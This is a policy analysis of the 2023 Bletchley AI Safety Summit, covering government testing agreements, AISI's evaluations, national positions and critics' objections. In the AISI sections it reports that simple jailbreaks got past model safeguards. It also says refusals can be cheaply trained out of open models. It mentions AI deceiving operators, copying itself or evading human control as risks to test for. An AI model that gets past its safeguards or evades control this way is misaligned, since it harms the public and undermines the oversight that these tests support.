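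Testing capabilities is more important for open-weight models because people can remove their safeguards. A good result on a safeguards test is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could do with such a model.

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse on 1 November, which reached a similar conclusion. According to the UK government's summary, companies had started to put some safeguards around their models, but governments needed to complement these safeguards. The summary called for governments, industry and experts to work together, "especially on testing". People were only beginning to understand how the models worked, and therefore how to build adequate safeguards.

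This summary connects testing to specific harms more directly than the Declaration does. In five short points, it moves from cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons to weak safeguards and the need for tests. It covers models that existed then, "GPT4 and equivalents", as well as future ones.

### The testing statement

On 2 November, the ten countries, the EU and the ten companies considered who should do the testing. Under the testing statement, which the UK government issued as chair, developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests and for fixing the problems they find. Governments recognised that they have an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place for models developed in their own countries.

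This division gave the United States the largest role, because most of the companies were American. The UK could claim Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and France could claim Mistral. Governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, when it was safe to do so. Eighteen of the Declaration's 28 countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya, did not take part, so they might have to rely on results that others chose to share.

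The participants wanted tests to cover capabilities in "critical domains, such as national security, safety of the population", as well as those that could cause significant societal harms. They did not mention biology or cyber attacks, which both fall under national security along with many other things, such as a hostile state's propaganda. The participants gave no reason for the broader wording, but it may have been easier for eleven governments and institutions to agree on, since each could decide what its own national security required.

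The reference to societal harms is more surprising, because in September the UK had left subjects such as bias and misinformation mainly to other forums. By including societal harms among the things to test for, the testing statement went beyond the UK's original agenda.

The participants set no thresholds in the statement and did not say what should happen if a model did badly in testing. They wanted external tests to address "potentially harmful capabilities" but did not ask for external tests of safeguards. In effect, they mentioned safeguards only when they said that developers are responsible for "the technical means of mitigating risks and addressing vulnerabilities".

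Some people at Bletchley wanted to go further. According to the UK government's Chair's Summary, participants discussed whether certain models should have to pass through "gates" before release, where developers would have to prove them safe. They also discussed testing models early in training, and several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The participants left these ideas for future meetings.

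### How the UK described the agreement

The UK presented the outcome in stronger terms than the participants had used. In the UK government's Chair's Summary, the countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. In the testing statement, governments had only recognised a role in seeing that external evaluations happened, and a private organisation could carry out those evaluations.

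Sunak's main argument for the plan was that companies were judging their own products. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes him as saying that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". In a nine-country survey that the government had reported the week before, a majority in every country wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore.

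UKTN (2023), a technology news site, found it unclear whether the companies' agreement was voluntary or binding. Bracknell News reported that it was voluntary, and that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary but wanted to move quickly without new laws. The statement's wording also supports the view that it was voluntary, since it describes what participants recognise, plan and hope to do.

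Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, welcomed the plan but warned that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability. UKTN reported that the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised to require companies to submit new models for independent tests before release. Without such a legal requirement, a company that refused to provide a model would break a political promise but face no penalty under the agreement.

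### What AISI set out to test

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the document in which the UK government set up the new institute, named the specific harms and listed four priorities for early evaluations.

| Area | What AISI planned to examine |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Whether a model could help malicious people with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, large-scale disinformation or obtaining weapons |
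| Societal impacts | Psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and effects on democracy |
| Safety and security of the system | How well safeguards work, where they fail, and whether a model's trained parameters are secure |
| Loss of control | Whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to people's attempts to intervene |

These priorities are more specific than the testing statement. They break "national security" down into cybercrime, biology, chemistry and weapons, and the UK used the term "dual-use", which the countries had avoided in the Declaration. But only the UK government had approved this list, and the other participants in the testing session had not agreed to test for the same things.

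Disinformation appears here among the capabilities that malicious people might use, as it had in the discussion paper but not in the Declaration.

The government also made safeguards a separate area of testing because, it said, current safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems. AISI would attack complete systems as a real adversary might and also examine individual safeguards. This went beyond the testing statement, in which participants had asked external evaluators to look at capabilities.

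The government said that companies were carrying out most evaluations of the leading models themselves, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A biologist at an AI company may not know which details would be most useful to a weapons programme, and a government would be reluctant to tell her.

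AISI's powers were much narrower than its list of subjects. The UK government said AISI was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. AISI could warn ministers and companies about a dangerous capability, but the company would decide what to do about it.

### Whether developers gave access

AISI needed access to the models for this work, and the UK's documents describe that access differently. Earlier in 2023, leading companies had promised AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to their models. In AISI's founding document, the UK government wrote that it "will seek" the same for the institute. In its Chair's Summary, the government welcomed the companies' commitments to allow testing before deployment. Sunak spoke of an agreement to deepen the "privileged access"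 the UK already had.

The texts also differed on timing. Sunak wanted AISI's evaluations ready to assess the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024. The UK government promised in the testing statement only to be ready to assess the next generation of models, "including those which will be deployed next year". AISI could have met that aim by testing the models after release.

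In February 2024, AISI's chair, Hogarth, announced that it had begun testing advanced systems for potentially harmful capabilities before deployment. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) refers to tests on one frontier model before its release and to "real engagement" from leading companies.

At least one developer therefore gave access before release, within about six months of the summit. AISI did not name the company or the model in the report. It also did not say how long its testers had, whether they could use a version without safeguards, or whether the developer changed anything as a result. These details matter because evaluators need enough time and the right kind of access to find serious problems, as the UK government had pointed out in *Emerging processes*. The phrase "real engagement" is also AISI's own, and AISI needed the cooperation of the companies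 it was describing.

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the government's technology department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, so the discussion paper's claim that governments had little capacity for testing was already less true of the UK.

### The first published results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. The results cover five publicly available language models, which AISI called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them. AISI tested their abilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology, and as agents that carry out tasks by themselves. It tested the models' safeguards separately.

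For chemistry and biology, AISI used more than 600 unpublished questions written by experts. Some resembled questions from a beginner with mistaken ideas, while others were highly specialised. Human experts had up to an hour for each question and could search the web. Most of the models performed about as well as the experts, but the comparison was not very precise because only two or three experts provided the human answers in three of the four subject areas, and 11 in the other.

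The models did less well in other areas. They could solve simple cyber security exercises but struggled with university-level ones. Two models completed 20% to 40% of the short agent tasks, which would take a human expert less than an hour, and no model completed any of the long ones.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the models harmful questions, first directly and then with basic jailbreaks. When asked directly, most models usually refused, though one complied with up to 28% of the questions in AISI's private set. With the jailbreaks, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

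Counting the best of five attempts raises the success rate. If a jailbreak works half the time and the attempts are independent, it will work at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. The measure is still realistic because a person who wants a harmful answer can try again.

AISI also tested whether jailbreaks made the models less accurate, because wrong answers are less useful to an attacker. It found no substantial loss of accuracy, but it measured this on harmless questions about similar subjects. The result therefore suggests that the harmful answers were accurate too, but does not prove it.

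The two sets of results are more worrying together than separately, because weak safeguards matter more when a model knows as much chemistry and biology as experts do. But expert-level answers do not show that a model would help anyone carry out an attack. AISI described its questions as tests of knowledge, and said that its work gave no assurance that any model was safe or unsafe.

AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model so the company could improve it. AISI has since said that feedback on specific attacks can help developers strengthen their safeguards. However, the published results identified the models by colour instead of name, so customers could not tell which products had done badly, and the companies faced little public pressure to fix them.

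### Testing after the first results

In its published approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute also planned to study human uplift, meaning how much more people can do with AI than with existing tools such as internet search. The discussion paper had no such studies to draw on for biology and chemistry. The institute later published a result of this kind on writing laboratory protocols.

techUK (2024), the trade association for Britain's technology industry, reported in February 2024 that testing before deployment would concentrate on misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. AISI now describes its work as testing leading systems both before and after launch. It still treats cyber misuse and the effectiveness of safeguards as separate research areas.

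AISI has also become more open about which models it tests. When it published its 2026 cyber results, it named Claude Mythos Preview, so outsiders could connect the findings to a particular company and product.

The developer's own policy still largely determines what happens after a bad test result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that most of the companies describe dangerous levels of capability and compare evaluation results with those levels to decide whether a model needs stronger protections. The UK government described essentially the same procedure in 2023 as responsible capability scaling.

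Six of the seven companies on the UK's 2023 list, all but Inflection, are among the 12 with policies. All the policies except those of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI state how often the company will evaluate its models. A written threshold makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company ignores a dangerous result, but the company can still rewrite the policy.

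## Which governments resisted or reshaped the emphasis on misuse?

The governments that wanted a different emphasis at Bletchley mostly did not dispute the danger of AI-assisted cyber attacks or biological weapons. The United States wanted to address harms that were already happening as well. China and the G7 stated the concern about misuse in their own terms, while the EU was negotiating a law built mainly around people's rights. India and other developing countries cared at least as much about access to the technology as about its risks.

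### The United States

Kamala Harris made the best-known challenge to the summit's scope in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the meeting at Bletchley. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with the same two dangers as the Declaration, cyber attacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Harris said that people often call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity, but that other threats were already causing harm and felt existential to many people too.

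Harris gave four examples: a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a public that cannot tell fact from fiction. The fake photographs are clearly misuse, and so is deliberate disinformation. Nobody intends the harm from the faulty algorithm or the biased facial recognition, so those cases are not misuse. Harris was therefore asking governments to take both smaller-scale misuse and unintended harms seriously.

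She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". The UK had defined safety almost as broadly in September, but then limited the summit to a small part of that range.

Before Harris spoke, a White House official told reporters that many people wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats such as cyber attacks and bioweapons (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). The official said the United States agreed that these were profound risks, but Harris believed governments "can and must address both categories of harm". This statement from a participant directly confirms that the United States wanted to broaden the emphasis on misuse, not replace it. The speech came too late to change the Declaration, which was published the same day, though American negotiators may have made the same argument in private.

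Two days earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which dealt with misuse in far more detail than the Declaration. As the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records, the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do so. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

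- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, in ways that enable powerful cyber attacks
- evading human control through deception

These examples fit the UK's two categories, misuse and loss of control, but they describe particular abilities that someone could test for.

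A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained why in a commentary (CNAS, 2023). Companies often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can easily train the refusals away. Modifying a large model might cost a few hundred dollars, when training it might have cost tens of millions.

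The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected a model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set permanent criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic sequences of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. It was probably lower because a specialised model can be capable with much less computing power than a general chatbot needs.

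The lower threshold gave biological models a clearer place in American policy than they had in the Declaration, which mentioned harmful narrow AI without saying how capable it had to be. But the order was not entirely clear either, because a protein design model might pass the threshold without being useful "across a wide range of contexts", which the definition of a dual-use foundation model required.

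Biden also addressed the physical side of biological misuse by telling officials to create a framework to encourage suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Government agencies would then require the researchers they funded to buy from suppliers who followed it. This was a practical response to the weak supply chains that the UK government had described in its discussion paper.

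The rest of the order was much broader and covered workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. In its opening principles, Biden listed biotechnology and cybersecurity first among AI's "most pressing security risks", a pairing very like the Declaration's. The UK cannot have taken the pairing from the published order, because the draft communiqué of 16 October already included it.

The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a new order in June 2026, he asked companies to voluntarily let the government examine some new models for 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. Officials are to choose those models by their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service lists nine sets of tasks under the new order, none about biological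 weapons.

### The European Union and France

The EU came to Bletchley in the middle of negotiations on its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the law, which predated ChatGPT, sorted uses of AI by the danger they posed to health, safety and fundamental rights. A system for choosing job applicants would face strict rules because it could discriminate, even if nobody meant it to. The UK had started from what the most capable models might do, rather than from how people use AI.

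In her speech on 2 November, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, called for independent scientists who could assess AI's risks, safety standards accepted worldwide, and an international system of alerts. She also wanted companies to report serious incidents, whether errors or misuse had caused them. She did not ask the summit to adopt the EU's approach. Her proposals would have worked for either kind of harm, so she broadened the discussion without arguing against the UK's priorities.

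France had a more specific interest in open-source AI. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* describes it as a core part of the French national strategy and notes that Mistral, a French company that published its models openly, had raised $113 million in its first month. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a government that took misuse very seriously might restrict them. France would then risk losing one of the few European companies that could compete with American ones.

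Michael Frank writes in the first part of CSIS's debrief that the concern about open models at Bletchley was "almost entirely aimed at Meta's Llama 2", an American model. France and the French company Mistral both joined the testing statement.

France's resistance became clearer two weeks after the summit. It joined Germany and Italy in circulating a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models under the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct for developers instead. The three governments objected to the method of regulation but did not deny that people could misuse the models.

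The EU included rules for general-purpose models in the final AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Unlike the American rules, it sets no lower threshold for biology. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Act's introductory text on these risks lists chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, discrimination and disinformation. The EU had written its own version and later added the Declaration's exact phrase, "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

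### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, the same day as Biden's order. The code grew out of the Hiroshima Process, one of the forums to which the UK had referred the subjects it left out, but it also covers misuse. Under the code, developers should look for ways their systems could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "including for non-state actors", and should assess offensive cyber capabilities. The same list includes bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

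In the second part of CSIS's debrief, Frank calls the code voluntary guidance. He thinks it emphasizes human rights, democracy and the rule of law because all seven G7 countries are liberal democracies. A policymaker told him the aim was to establish basic principles among like-minded countries and bring in others later.

The G7 broadened the emphasis beyond misuse in its own code of conduct. The UK helped write that code, so it accepted a long list of risks at the G7 while arguing for a short one at Bletchley. The two positions are consistent if the UK simply wanted a focused meeting. The UK's role in writing the code also makes it harder to argue that the British government thought bias and disinformation unimportant.

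The same countries dominated the testing session at Bletchley. All seven G7 members and the EU took part, and the only other countries were Australia, the Republic of Korea and Singapore.

### China

President Xi Jinping announced China's own plan two weeks before the summit, at a Beijing forum on the country's Belt and Road investment programme. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the plan to the General Assembly under five agenda items, including one on the criminal use of information technology.

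The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs, and to keep AI under human control. China had therefore publicly supported addressing both of the UK's categories, misuse and loss of control, before the Declaration, though the initiative did not name cyber attacks or biological weapons.

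Much of the Initiative concerns the conduct of states. In it, China opposed using AI to spread disinformation or intervene in another country's affairs, and asked major countries in particular to be prudent about military AI. In London, Harris announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible use of military AI. Both countries thus addressed military AI, which the UK had excluded from its assessment of security risks, though each did so in its own document.

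China differed from the UK mainly over access to AI. It argued that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase probably refers to American trade restrictions. According to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI amid tech clash* (2023), the United States had recently restricted sales to China of two advanced chips made by Nvidia. Treating powerful AI as a potential weapon gives governments a stronger reason for such restrictions, so China had an interest in keeping the concern about misuse narrow.

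Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, repeated these points at Bletchley. Reuters quotes him on the "equal rights" of large and small countries to build and use AI. He also called for countries to share knowledge about it. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the delegation promoted the Initiative at the summit and asked countries to give equal weight to development and security.

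The Initiative also calls for AI technologies to be available "under open-source terms", which is hard to reconcile with strict controls on misuse. A roundtable at Bletchley chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was more cautious about open models. According to the UK government's summary, the risk that they would enable misuse merited "particular concern", though participants also wanted an open discussion of the benefits. The roundtable's view was not necessarily the Chinese government's, even though Yi chaired it.

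China did not take part in the testing statement of 2 November, and the public evidence suggests that the UK did not want it to. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions for like-minded countries (Meyer, 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*). The participants wrote in the statement that they would work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, so the obstacle was presumably that its interests were not considered aligned.

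China may not have been fully excluded from the second day. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, write that Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders that day, though nobody publicly acknowledged his attendance at the time. Several sessions took place on 2 November, so he could have attended others without joining the one on testing.

### India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria

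India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria all endorsed the Declaration but did not take part in the testing statement. India's position is the clearest of the four. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, its minister for electronics and technology at the summit, warned governments not to let innovation get ahead of regulation, as he thought they had with social media. His examples of the result included misinformation, which the UK had mostly left to other forums. India therefore broadened the emphasis, and its concerns went well beyond economic development.

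India had also chaired the G20, a group of large economies that includes Brazil and China, when its leaders met in New Delhi that September. Their declaration called for a list of principles that began with protection of human rights, transparency, fairness and accountability and ended with privacy and data protection. The Bletchley Declaration's third paragraph has almost the same list in the same order. Its fifth paragraph also repeats the G20's wording on a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises AI's benefits and takes account of its risks. The drafters at Bletchley seem to have borrowed language that many of the participating governments had already accepted.

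There is less evidence for the separate positions of Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, because the UK government's roundtable summaries do not attribute points to particular countries. The summaries do show that participants raised development. Participants in one roundtable wanted governments to address the digital divide (unequal access to technology) through education and skills. Those in another wanted international cooperation to narrow global inequalities "rather than widen them". According to the UK government's summary of the second day, participants discussed how AI could help with poverty, food supply and universal healthcare.

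These concerns affect policy on misuse too, because testers abroad may work in other languages and have other kinds of user in mind. In the testing statement, the participants said they would look to support "the development of safety testing capabilities with developing country partners", but did not promise money or set a date.

People from poorer countries who were not in government had little chance to influence the discussion. Hall and Ray describe their representation as "middling at best" and note that participants from outside government had a month's notice or less. Visas for the UK took about three weeks on average.

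### Matching the positions to the text

Several passages in the Declaration resemble earlier statements by particular governments, but every match in the table is an inference. The White House briefing confirms what Harris wanted her speech to achieve, but it doesn't confirm that American negotiators asked for any of this wording.

| Passage in the Declaration | Governments with a similar position | Reason for caution |
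|---|---|---|
| Human rights, fairness, bias and privacy are "critically important" | United States, EU, China | The list of subjects closely follows the G20 text |
| A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | India, France | The G20 text and the UK's own white paper also use "pro-innovation" |
| Categories of risk based on "national circumstances" | EU, China | Both wanted to classify AI by risk, and many countries want freedom to write their own laws |
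| "Common principles and codes of conduct" | G7 members | Other groups also had AI principles |
| "Bridging the digital divide" and helping developing countries | China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria | Such language is common in international declarations |

The match with the G7 is probably the strongest, because the group had published guiding principles and a code of conduct two days earlier. The phrase "national circumstances" is the least informative, because it would have suited both the EU, which was about to pass a detailed law, and the United States, which had no such law. It would also have suited China, whose government would not want other countries to judge its domestic rules.

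Resemblance alone is weak evidence that a government shaped a passage. The paragraph on human rights resembles the position of the United States, since Harris spoke about discrimination on the day of the Declaration, but it also resembles China's Initiative, which had called for fairness and privacy. Its list probably came from the G20's New Delhi declaration.

### Why the cyber discussion left out states

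The US government worried about China's hackers at least as much as about criminals. Frank mentions Chinese espionage against AI companies and signs that China's government was using generative AI for disinformation. But the cyber discussion at Bletchley seems to have been limited to non-state actors. The UK's summary of the session on misuse refers to "less sophisticated bad actors", which does not describe a major power's intelligence service.

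The most likely explanation is Frank's, that the UK wanted China at the summit and wanted to avoid an argument between rivals. Michelle Donelan called China's attendance a "massive" gesture, according to NBC DFW, and compared AI to climate change, where countries achieve little by acting alone. Every delegation could agree to oppose terrorists and criminals, and China had named both in its own Initiative. No government has publicly given this as its reason, so it remains an inference.

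Another possible reason, which does not depend on China, is that the United States and the UK conduct cyber operations of their own, and a statement against AI-assisted attacks by states might have restricted them too. Countries were also already discussing at the United Nations how states should behave in cyberspace, so the UK's argument about duplication would have applied.

The United States gave up little by leaving misuse by states out of the declaration, because it could act against China without the summit. It had restrictions on chips, and Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. For biological weapons, by contrast, the tests that the order required companies to report concerned weapons in the hands of "non-state actors".

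Britain, too, discussed state attackers more openly outside the summit, notably in the National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts of January 2024.

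## What did critics outside government object to, and what were the replies?

Trade unions, campaigners and researchers complained mainly that the summit distracted governments from people AI was already harming, gave large companies too much influence, could lead to restrictions on open-weight models, and produced commitments that were too weak. Few of them denied that AI could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a weapon.

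Some of the critics' demands conflict. Strict rules would satisfy people who found the Declaration weak, but might also help large companies, which can more easily afford to comply than small ones.

### Harm that was already happening

In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners called the summit a "missed opportunity". The TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla among the signatories.

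The signatories accused the government of speculating about remote "existential risks" while AI was already harming millions of people. They cited employers who fire workers by algorithm, lenders who judge applicants by their identity or postcode, and police forces that use discredited methods to predict crime. Their best argument was that dealing with these problems would also prepare governments for future ones. A regulator that has investigated a faulty loan algorithm could use the same inspectors and experience on a more dangerous system.

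The letter is less convincing about misuse. The signatories did not mention cyber attacks or biological weapons, and they treated the summit's agenda as remote even though criminals were already using AI to imitate voices and deceive people.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a more careful case in September. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, pointed out that "AI safety" had no settled meaning, and sorted AI's harms into four kinds:

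- accidental harms, such as a self-driving car crash
- misuse, such as when someone generates misinformation with a chatbot
- supply chain harms, such as poor working conditions for people who help to build AI systems
- structural harms, such as a few companies gaining too much power over a market

They thought all four could reasonably count as safety. Harm depends on where people use a system as well as how capable it is. For example, an employer's simple program for sorting job applications is far less capable than ChatGPT, but it might discriminate against thousands of people.

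Davies and Birtwistle warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would exclude every existing system. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023), who supported the summit, unintentionally illustrated this concern in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*. They wrote that the public version of GPT-4 was not frontier AI, and that only an early version, which OpenAI kept in-house, qualified. The UK counted GPT-4 as a frontier system, so even supporters disagreed about what the summit covered.

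The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers did not want governments to ignore extreme risks. They said the choice between addressing those risks and addressing other harms "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release and holding developers accountable would help with many kinds of harm.

The UK did give present harms some time at Bletchley. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired one of the first day's eight roundtables, on the effects of frontier AI becoming part of society. According to the UK government's summary, the group called the societal risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to involve citizens in decisions about its use. It also wanted evaluations to measure effects on society and to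 consider how people use a model in practice.

Schaake, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society attendees also signed a joint statement, reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. They asked governments to enforce existing laws that applied to AI, require independent testing, and give regulators powers to punish companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed too, so the demands did not come only from people who doubted those risks.

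The UK government mainly replied that other forums were already dealing with subjects such as bias. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford also said the small venue limited the summit to about 100 attendees. The size of the venue does not explain the choice of guests.

Caetano and Simpson-Young replied to the charge of speculation by arguing that a single AI disaster could turn the public against the whole technology, much as Chernobyl and Fukushima had damaged the nuclear industry, and that people would then lose AI's benefits. This is a reason to work on extreme risks even for someone who mainly wants AI to help people now. But they overstated the evidence when they called existing models "proven" to be capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic. That same week, the UK's discussion paper had called it unclear whether models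 offered anything beyond web search.

In a joint statement, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists also called misuse a near-term risk because people could easily bypass AI models' safety filters. The statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, an AI safety research group based at the University of California, Berkeley.

The Declaration itself satisfied some people who shared the unions' priorities. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, the British professional body for computing, was pleased that the Declaration covered disinformation, which he thought more pressing than existential risk.

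### The influence of large companies

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a New York think tank, was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to Axios. On the second day, she warned government leaders and company executives that they could further entrench "the dominance of a handful of private actors". The institute published her speech as Kak (2023), *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*.

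Kak thought people at the summit assumed that AI would improve by getting larger. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, which only a few companies control. She named Nvidia for chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud services. She also considered this concentration a security problem, because many businesses could fail together if they depended on the same supplier.

Concern about misuse could strengthen these companies further. They know the most advanced models best, so governments need their advice, and they could use that position to obtain rules that suit them, a problem called regulatory capture. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), computer scientist Peta Masters worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists and overclaiming. Axios reports that executives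 at some medium-sized companies were frustrated that the UK had reserved its invitations for companies with the largest models.

Caetano and Simpson-Young accepted much of this criticism. They wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had influenced the summit. They thought this was desirable because the companies understood their own models, but they also saw a risk that the companies would protect their lead and avoid responsibility for harm. They proposed that the summit discuss developers' legal liability, and that independent experts and advocates of open-source AI join any follow-up group.

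Participants in the summit's scientific roundtable had similar worries. According to the UK government's summary, they warned against the concentration of power "we have seen with the internet" and wanted developers to remain responsible for proving that their models were safe.

Kak nonetheless praised the plan to test models before release. She called the agreement with companies "fragile" until lawmakers made it binding, and asked whether the testers would have enough access, resources and legal protection. She also wanted bad test results to prevent a company from releasing a system widely until it had dealt with the risks.

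Independent testing answers part of her objection, because companies no longer control all the information about their models. But AISI had no power to stop a release, so the companies still made the final decision.

### Open-weight models

Some critics feared that governments would use the risk of misuse as a reason to restrict open-weight models. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed, acknowledged that malicious people could abuse open models. But it argued that the same was true of closed models and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

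Kak and Schaake signed the statement, as did France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and several people from the French company Mistral. The signatories disagreed about how developers should release open models, so the statement is better evidence of opposition to a general clampdown than of support for releasing everything.

Meta had a lot at stake because it had published the weights of Llama 2. Two of its leading researchers, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, signed Mozilla's statement, but their signatures did not commit the company. Meta and Mistral took part in the UK Government's session on safety testing, so they did not treat openness as a reason to refuse tests.

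The main argument against open release came from the summit's roundtable on unpredictable advances. According to the UK government's summary, no one can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agreed that release is irreversible, that developers cannot easily monitor how people use open models, and that users can remove their safeguards. They disputed the marginal risk. The paper's 25 authors include Pineau and employees of other organisations that develop, host or promote open models, but also the computer scientist Dawn Song, who signed the statement by Bengio and other scientists calling for stricter controls.

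### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out the marginal risk of an open model. Suppose a pub landlord is worried about people cheating at her weekly quiz by using an open-weight model on a phone. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | The pub quiz |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A player with an ordinary phone secretly asks the model for answers |
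| Establish the existing risk | With only search engines available, someone cheats at 10 quizzes in every 100 |
| List the existing defences | The landlord bans phones and watches the room, and thick walls block some of the phone signal |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Closed chatbots raise the figure to 12, and open models then raise it to 14 |
| Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk | The landlord could collect phones at the door |
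| State uncertainties and assumptions | Some cheating goes unnoticed, and players might start to wear smart glasses |

Open models aren't to blame for all 14 quizzes. Open and closed models together add four compared with search engines alone, while open models add two compared with a pub where people can already use closed chatbots. Both comparisons are legitimate, so people need to say which one they are making.

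The difference comes from the existing defences. Thick walls block the phone signal that a search engine or closed chatbot needs, but they don't stop someone from using a model stored on the phone. If the landlord collects everyone's phones, most of the added risk disappears.

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects including biosecurity, cyber attacks and scams. They found that six were incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society, but this did not mean that they were wrong.

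They also tried the method on two real problems. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made the images much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find. The Declaration names cybersecurity as a special concern but not this kind of abuse, which Harris had raised in her speech.

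Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. The second limit matters particularly for open models, because their release cannot be undone.

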